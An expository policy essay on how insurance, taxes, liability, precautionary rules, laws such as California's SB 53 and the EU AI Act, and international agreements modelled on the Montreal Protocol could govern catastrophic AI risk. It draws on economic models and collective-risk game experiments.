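The US government already asks insurers to estimate what a hypothetical terrorist attack would cost them, as part of a programme that shares the cost of terrorism insurance. Congress created the programme after many insurers stopped covering terrorism following the attacks of September 2001. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

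The government could ask each insurer which of its customers would lose money, and how much its policies would pay, if an AI-enabled attack cut off electricity to the north-eastern United States for two weeks. The government could then add up the answers, and an insurer might discover that one event could produce thousands of claims at once. This exercise would help with correlated losses and might persuade some insurers to offer limited cover.

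The exercise would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. It also would put no money at stake, so it would affect developers only if somebody used the results to set a premium, a fee or a tax.

### Taxes on AI risk

A government can collect a tax without an insurer or a court. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, but calls its probability inherently speculative. A government would therefore probably tax something it could measure, such as the computing power used to train a model.

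A tax's effect on safety depends on what is taxed. Suppose every training run above a certain size incurs a $100 million tax. A dangerous model and a safe one of the same size would incur the same tax, so it would encourage developers to train fewer or smaller models, but not to make a model of a given size safer. If the government returned $60 million for each model that passed an independent safety test, a developer would have a reason to spend up to $60 million on passing. But the developer might learn to pass the test without making the model much safer.

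Faivre and Cen suggest taxing development when the harm is hard to reverse, and taxing use when the harm grows with use. For example, once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, nobody can withdraw it, so a tax on each later use would come too late.

Taxes have practical advantages. Governments already know how to collect and audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. A tax can also pay for oversight. The federal centre that tests advanced AI models was due to receive at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a tenth of what the tax in the example would raise from one training run. But developers may move their training abroad or lobby for exemptions, and victims receive nothing unless the law reserves money for them.

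### Choosing and combining instruments

| Instrument | Who sets the price | Effect on care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Rewards precautions that insurers can check | Cover for one company stops at about $20 billion |
| Deposit | The government sets the amount | Puts the company's own money at stake | Ties up a lot of money |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Rewards care if investors charge careful companies less | Disputes over whether AI caused the disaster |
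| Joint liability | A formula divides the unpaid damages | Gives rivals a reason to watch one another | Collusion, and the threat to bankrupt an industry may not be credible |
| Mutual insurer | The member companies | Lets experts in rival companies demand precautions | Members may agree on low standards |
| Government cover for a fee | A survey of experts | Rewards anything that lowers the experts' estimate | Experts may share the same mistake |
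| Risk tax | The legislature | Discourages whatever the government taxes | Computing power is a poor measure of danger |

A government could combine several of these in layers. For example, insurance could cover the first $20 billion of harm, a pool of developers the next few hundred billion, and the government the rest in return for a fee. Each layer should charge only for the harm it covers. If a developer paid a fee for the whole expected harm and also remained liable for damages, it would pay twice for the same risk and might abandon a model that was worth releasing.

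## Setting precautionary rules before harm is proved

A developer that pays a fee for a risky model can still release it. If experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.01% when it is really 1%, the fee will be a hundredth of what it should be, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the disaster happens. If people couldn't recover from such a disaster, a government may prefer to restrict the activity first and relax the restriction as evidence comes in.

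### When a rule has to come first

Shavell compares liability with regulation on four considerations. Two favour liability: companies usually know more about their products than a regulator does, and courts cost money only when somebody sues, whereas inspectors cost money every year. The other two favour regulation: a company may be unable to pay for all the harm, and victims may never manage to sue it.

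Liability works well for a faulty bicycle brake because the maker understands brakes, can afford to pay for a broken leg, and is easy to identify. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, the case for regulation is good, because the developer couldn't pay for the harm and victims might never trace it to the developer. Inspection would also be fairly cheap, since only a few companies build such models. The developer still knows far more than the regulator, so a useful rule would require it to share what it knows. Shavell also saw no need to choose between liability and regulation. A rule can set a minimum, and the threat of damages can encourage care beyond it.

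A tax on harm works badly when developers and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose an algorithm would earn its developer $200 million, and the regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of doing $5 billion of harm. If the tax is due only if the harm occurs, a developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay $50 million and releases the algorithm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that such taxes can't produce the best outcome when the regulator doesn't know what developers expect. They propose that the regulator decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow the algorithm's release or withdraw it.

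### Three versions of precaution

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version permits early action but doesn't specify how much.

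Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, anyone who wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. Regulators treat new medicines roughly this way, though they accept side effects if the benefits are large enough.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong one as a general rule. He proposed a narrower principle that lets regulators take special measures to prevent a catastrophic worst case when nobody can reliably estimate its probability. They must still consider what those measures cost and whether they create new dangers.

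Suppose tests can't show whether a new model would help a beginner make a pathogen. Under the weak version, a regulator could require a $10 million filter without waiting for proof. Under the strong version, the developer couldn't release the model until it had shown that the model wouldn't help. Under Sunstein's version, the regulator could hold the model back if the delay wouldn't cost too much and was unlikely to cause a comparable disaster.

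### When the rarest outcomes matter most

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known mathematical argument for worrying about extreme outcomes in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" has four steps:

1. Extreme outcomes are so rare that nobody knows how quickly their probability falls as they get worse.
2. Allowing for this ignorance makes the probability fall slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail.
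3. The poorer a disaster leaves people, the more each further loss hurts. In a standard economic formula, the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. If the loss grows faster than its probability falls, the expected loss is infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

In the table, each loss is ten times as bad as the one above it. It is a hundred times less likely if the tail is thin, but only five times less likely if the tail is fat.

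| Loss of welfare, in money terms | Chance with a thin tail | Expected loss | Chance with a fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001% | $0.1 billion | 0.04% | $40 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.000001% | $0.01 billion | 0.008% | $80 billion |

The total hardly rises after the first row if the tail is thin, but with a fat tail each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. An analyst who stopped at $10 trillion in the fat-tailed case would miss most of the danger.

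William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, objected that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and welfare falls without limit as people approach ruin. A society with such preferences would give up nearly all its income to avoid an extremely small chance of disaster, which no real society does. If losses have an upper limit, the total is finite. With a limit of $1,000 trillion, the total in the table would be $150 billion.

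Weitzman took the theorem as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on how the analyst treats the extremes, and he did not recommend unlimited spending. Even with the limit, more than half of the $150 billion comes from the rarest outcome, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. The theorem also doesn't help much in choosing between two options with fat tails, because it makes both expected losses infinite.

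### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh noted that Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion without relying on Weitzman's theorem. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of roughly $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the coronavirus pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%.

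People shouldn't pay the full amount if the money would achieve little, so Jones adjusts for how well the spending works. For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately

Share = *WTP* − 1 / (*ξT*)

*WTP* is what people would pay to remove the avoidable part of the risk, as a share of one year's GDP. *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *ξ* is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove.

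In his main example, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and it arrives in ten years. *WTP* is then about 60%. With *ξ* at one half, the second term is 20%, which suggests spending 40% of GDP a year. The approximation is inaccurate for such a large share, and the exact answer is 15.8% a year for ten years. This spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

If the risk were 0.1% instead, *WTP* would be only 6% and the formula would give a negative number, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount was 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. None of these results gives any weight to future generations.

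The calculation depends heavily on *ξ*, which nobody has measured. Five per cent of American GDP is about $1.4 trillion a year, and it is unclear how safety researchers could use that much money. The result is better evidence for a large increase in spending than for any particular budget.

Jones also assumes that somebody will build the technology, while Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether anyone should. They find that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to lower the chance of extinction, and would often prefer not to build AI that can do all human work if any risk of extinction remained. That preference can reverse if wellbeing could rise without limit as people got richer, because the possible gains might then outweigh even extinction.

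### Waiting in order to learn

A slower rollout can give people more time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have switched can't switch back.

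In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. If it happens, half of the industries that have switched to the new technology would be stuck with it, and each of these would suffer yearly damage of one to five times its output. The chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

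It is best to adopt the new technology first in the industries where the damage would be smallest and last in the most dangerous ones. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt it. By the paper's formula, even the safest industry should wait about 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one.

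Full adoption of a more promising technology should take longer, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. If the technology improves 1.8 points a year faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. For the most dangerous industries, this added damage outweighs the extra benefit of switching early.

Companies would switch to the new technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each industry could correct this, but it would require detailed knowledge of the harm. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, and let the others choose when to adopt it. For instance, a hospital could use AI to schedule appointments before a power company could use it to control the grid. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some policy of this kind improves on leaving companies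 alone whenever they bear less than the full damage in every industry.

In the model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. This assumption is plausible for dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory, but less so for those that appear only when millions of people use a product. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that small experiments might be better if people learn about the danger by using the technology, and that faster adoption could be best if rules or other safeguards can prevent misuse.

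### Is a year's delay worth $1 trillion?

Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system for a year would cost the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, and that developers could use the year to halve the chance of a $500 trillion loss. If that chance is *p*, waiting is worthwhile when

½ × *p* × $500 trillion > $1 trillion

The delay would prevent more expected harm than it costs whenever *p* is above 0.4%. At 0.1%, it would prevent $250 billion of expected harm, a quarter of its cost. At 1%, it would prevent $2.5 trillion.

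Expert estimates don't settle whether the true risk is above or below 0.4%. Growiec and Prettner report estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction ranging from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%. These estimates also cover all future AI systems rather than just one. Someone who puts the overall risk at 5% might put the risk from a single system at 0.05%, and then the delay would not be worthwhile.

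The answer depends just as much on what people do with the year.

| Share of the risk that a year's delay removes | Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| None | Never |

A year of testing might halve the risk by exposing dangerous designs or giving engineers time to develop a safeguard. If developers do nothing useful in that year, a delay costing $1 trillion only postpones the risk by a year.

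The example also shows when to stop waiting. Suppose each further year of waiting costs another $1 trillion and halves the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 1%, it is worth waiting two years. By then the risk is 0.25%, and a third year would cost more than it saved. If the risk starts at 10%, it is worth waiting five years.

### The costs of caution

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that developers should generally be free to innovate without first asking permission. Thierer argues that making them prove a system is harmless would mean fewer products, higher prices and slower growth, and would stop people from learning by trial and error. He makes an exception for some uses of AI, such as pervasive police surveillance with facial recognition.

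Forgone benefits can also include saved lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower development, but he also recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a year's delay led to a million deaths that new medicines would have prevented, and each life was valued at $10 million, the delay in the example would cost $11 trillion instead of $1 trillion. It would then be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was above 4.4%. However, the same value per life must apply to the disaster, so $500 trillion corresponds to 50 million deaths. If the disaster killed all eight billion people, the threshold would fall to about 0.03%.

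Taken literally, a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option. Releasing an AI system might cause a pandemic, and withholding it might leave doctors without the tools to stop one, so a regulator who requires proof of safety can allow neither. Sunstein made this objection to the principle in general, which is why his own version counts the risks that a precaution creates.

Proving safety can also require a great deal of testing. To be 95% sure that a system fails in fewer than one use in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when people will use the system in ways nobody has thought of. A law that requires proof of safety therefore needs to state how much proof is enough.

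### Rivals who may not wait

Thierer calls proposals for a pause futile because many countries would refuse to stop while their adversaries continued. In the example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous system during the year. Waiting then prevents harm only in the other 20% of cases, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 2%, instead of 0.4%. A rule that binds both rivals would bring the threshold back to 0.4%. A national law binds only the companies within its reach, so binding the others would depend on agreements between states.

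Developers may sincerely want rules that they won't follow alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait. According to the investor newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei believes that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A 90-day wait for each new model could therefore use up a quarter to a half of that lead. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips.

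The same calls also raise suspicions about motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. In September Sacks had told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

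Some rules would favour large companies. If outside evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small companies but might discourage them from catching up. A waiting period could have the opposite effect if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because it would hold back the leader while others caught up.

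Investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt Anthropic. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though other news could have contributed. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check who pays for it and who is exempt, but it doesn't show the danger is imaginary.

### Laws already in force

A precautionary rule needs a trigger that determines whom it covers and when. It must also specify who has to prove what and how any restriction ends.

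California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

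SB 53 doesn't require a developer to prove that a model is safe, and it gives the state no power to block a release. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own published plan, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company from skipping a precaution if it had to spend $1 billion on it. The law mainly lets outsiders compare what companies promise with what they do.

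New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that removed this ban.

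The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unless the developer supplies evidence that rebuts this presumption, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models that were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

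Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. If the Commission itself has classed a model as a systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months but must give new reasons.

Computing power is a practical trigger for precautionary rules because it is easy to measure before training begins. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but a developer can't be sure what a model can do until after building it. Rules that apply only at release come too late if someone steals the model, or if it causes harm inside the company, before then.

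### Two proposals in the United States

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but sets out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe the details:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
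- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

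These principles place the burden of proof on different parties. To block a model, the government would have to find an unacceptable risk through a defined procedure. Under the last principle, the developer would have to show that its safeguards had kept up.

Amodei argues that voluntary restraint can't replace a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. But his plan is an outline, and Congress has not passed anything like it.

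Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It would outlaw any system that can match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

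The definition is so broad that a court might find that the ban covers systems now in daily use, since the best current models already match people on many kinds of mental work. The ban also includes no conditions for lifting it. Even if researchers learned how to control superintelligence, Congress would have to repeal the law before anyone could build it.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Burden of proof | Exit condition | Status in early December 2026 |
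|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer discloses its plans, and the state must prove a violation | None needed, because it doesn't stop releases | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 | None needed | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Developer rebuts the presumption or wins a reassessment | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
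| Amodei's plan | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | The government justifies a block, and the developer shows that safety has kept up | 60 to 90 days for the wait, and better safeguards for the capability levels | Outline for a law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI for the pause, superintelligence for the ban | The developer needs approval after the pause | New agency and rules for the pause, none for the ban | Introduced, not passed |

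If the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Stanton reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and want to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. A federal law could also weaken the state laws. The Senate draft on liability would override state AI laws, but Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

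### How a wait should end

A fixed waiting period is easy to enforce, and it limits how fast AI progress can compound. If each new model must wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, AI can go through at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however quickly the models work. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if self-improving AI took six more generations of models to become dangerously capable, which he calls an optimistic assumption, the wait would add only 84 days in total. The proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer.

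Another weakness of a fixed period is that it ends on the same day whether the tests went well or badly. In the earlier example, the right length of delay depended on how much risk remained. Anthropic has tied its releases to a condition instead, pausing them until it gets better at detecting misuse. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar condition for the whole industry. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, they want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

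A condition based on evidence can also go wrong. If the standard is impossible to meet, a temporary pause becomes permanent. If developers write the test themselves, they may choose one they already pass. A pause that lasts until a new agency is ready could outlast the danger if Congress delays the agency's budget.

A legislature could require a minimum wait of 90 days, followed by a test that an independent body designs and runs. It would still have to decide what happens if the results are unclear when the time runs out. If the developer may then go ahead, the regulator has 90 days to prove danger, whereas if the restriction continues, the developer must prove safety, however long that takes.

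## Monitoring slow harms internationally and getting states to comply

A waiting period that binds rivals in other countries needs an international agreement and a way to tell whether everyone is keeping it. For a harm that builds up slowly, governments have to choose what to measure, get access to measure it, decide what level should trigger action, and give each country a reason to comply.

Choosing what to measure is difficult because a slow harm can look like chance variation. Suppose doctors who work with AI gradually get worse at finding precancerous growths without it, and the share of unassisted examinations in which they find one falls from 28% to 26%. A hospital that does 1,000 such examinations a year would expect to find growths in 280, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 250 to 310, so nobody would notice a fall to 260. If 100 such hospitals pooled their records,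 they would expect 28,000, give or take about 300, and a fall to 26,000 would be unmistakable. But this works only if the hospitals count in the same way and started counting before they adopted AI.

Governments would also have to share their records, and some would rather not reveal how well their hospitals are doing. Evidence is even harder to get when a company or military laboratory holds it.

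The level that triggers action has to allow for delay. If a harm grows by a fraction *g* each year, and countries need *d* years to detect it, agree on a response and carry it out, they can keep it below a limit *L* only if they start when it reaches

Trigger = *L* / (1 + *g*)^*d*

If a harm grows 20% a year and action takes five years to have an effect, states have to start acting when the harm reaches 40% of the limit. If the harm doubles every year, they have to start at 3%, when it may still look trivial. They have to start even earlier if illness appears long after exposure, because people already exposed will still fall ill.

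As with DuPont's incinerator, a country's decision to comply depends partly on the chance of being caught. If better monitoring raised that chance from 20% to 80%, the penalty needed to deter a country from cheating for a $10 billion gain would fall from $50 billion to $12.5 billion.

### Experiments with a shared threshold

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether fear of a common disaster is reason enough to comply. They gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all.

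When the risk of loss was 90%, players in a group that shared the cost equally would each keep €20, while players in a group that gave nothing could expect only €4 each. Even so, only about half the groups reached the target.

This success rate can vary between experiments. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) ran the same game with members of the public at a fair in Barcelona, and every group succeeded. Players gave generously in the early rounds and stopped once the target was safe. Groups whose players started with different amounts of money also succeeded, but the poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%.

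In both experiments the players knew exactly how much their group needed to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied whether players knew this. Their 500 students played once, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, buying the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell below a threshold. The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150.

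| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss, out of ten | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row bought enough chips to have at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss.

Cooperation collapsed almost exactly where the theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the range is ten chips wide and the group has already reached it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, so a selfish player buys the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip cuts the chance by only five percentage points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish player doesn't buy it. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than about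 15.8 chips.

Uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be hinders cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), cooperation continued under the first kind of uncertainty but broke down under the second.

Scientists may be able to locate a threshold more precisely as it gets closer. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such a warning would come in time. Its 240 participants played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each started with $40 and lost 90% of their remaining money if the group contributed too little. At the start of the sixth round, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

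| What the players knew about the threshold | Average contribution per group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to between $84 and $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to between $108 and $132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the wide one made little difference. The chance of avoiding the loss rose from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise was not statistically significant.

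Groups that received the narrow warning could have eliminated the risk of disaster by contributing $132, or $22 per player. Only two of the ten did so. Most groups aimed for about $120, which saved each player about $2 but left an even chance of disaster.

A warning about AI would probably be much less precise than either of these, since experts disagree about whether a dangerous threshold exists. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, people cooperate even less when they know of no threshold than when they face an uncertain one. This suggests that cooperation will be especially hard to get on slow, diffuse harms, which may get a little worse each year without crossing any threshold.

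Governments can set a threshold themselves, such as a limit on the computing power used in a training run. Everyone would know exactly where the limit was, but a country that crossed it would not automatically suffer serious harm, so other countries would have to penalize it.

Penalties can fail to increase cooperation and can discourage those who already cooperate. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, divided groups of nine students into teams of three. In one version, teams earned a private refund as they approached a target of their own, and the groups contributed significantly more than the overall target required. In another, teams could pay to fine one another. They did so about nine times per game, but contributions were no higher than in groups that couldn't impose fines. Members who had paid their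 share were also fined when their team was punished, and they then gave less. Sanctions on a country can likewise lead companies there that were following the rules to comply less.

### What student groups can show about states

Most of this evidence comes from students. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies, of which 92 used only students and 21 included people such as policymakers or workers in affected industries. Martin and colleagues think threshold games fit treaty negotiations fairly well, but most games start with no history of cooperation or mistrust, and players cooperate by giving money rather than giving up something profitable.

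Negotiators may share some of the weaknesses seen in students. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes a survey of 217 people at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them negotiators, and a similar exercise with 113 business students. Each person assigned probabilities to four ranges of future warming. Only 18% gave figures that added up to 100%, with no significant difference between the two samples. But the students had less reason to let a national agenda influence their beliefs, and estimating probabilities is a very different task from deciding whether to give up an industry.

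Unlike the students in these experiments, states can also write binding treaties, trade favours on other subjects and punish one another for decades. But states can hide what they do, whereas players in the ten-round games saw everyone's exact contributions after each round. Because of these differences, the experiments cannot provide a reliable estimate of how often real treaties fail, but they are good evidence that an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation and that a shared danger may not be enough to secure it.

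### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The protection of the ozone layer is the best example of states controlling a slow global harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The damage would cause skin cancers decades later in every country, regardless of which one had released the gas.

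In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty, so the first agreement could be modest and still lead to a ban.

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, so governments had few plants to watch. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but it cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. The substitutes cost more to make, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

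DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs in 1986. A worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes, whereas a limit only in the US would shift sales to European rivals. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue. Yet in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel convened by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then, both the science and the company's commercial interest favoured a phase-out, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

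The United States had an unusually strong reason to lead. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The countries were therefore what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member would gain by acting alone.

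Countries could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and sold CFCs to everyone else, so the protocol restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, between members and non-members.

To see how this works, suppose ten countries can each phase out a chemical for $2 billion, and each phase-out brings every country $1 billion of benefit. A country that acts loses $1 billion by doing so, although each would gain $8 billion if all ten acted. Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider $300 million for every member. If there are three members, an outsider loses $900 million and still prefers to stay out. If there are four, it loses $1.2 billion and prefers to join. Each new member then makes staying out more expensive. (The example ignores what members lose by trading less.)

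Such a treaty needs enough members at the start. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until it had been ratified by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled.

Poorer countries had done little to deplete the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved roughly $4 billion of spending. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, other countries offered it money on the condition that it close its CFC plants, and the last of these plants stopped production in 2000.

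Barrett and Dannenberg give much of the credit to the trade restrictions, as do Hurlstone and colleagues. This is plausible, but the money, the substitutes and the American lead all came within a few years of one another, so nobody can say how well the restrictions would have worked alone. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

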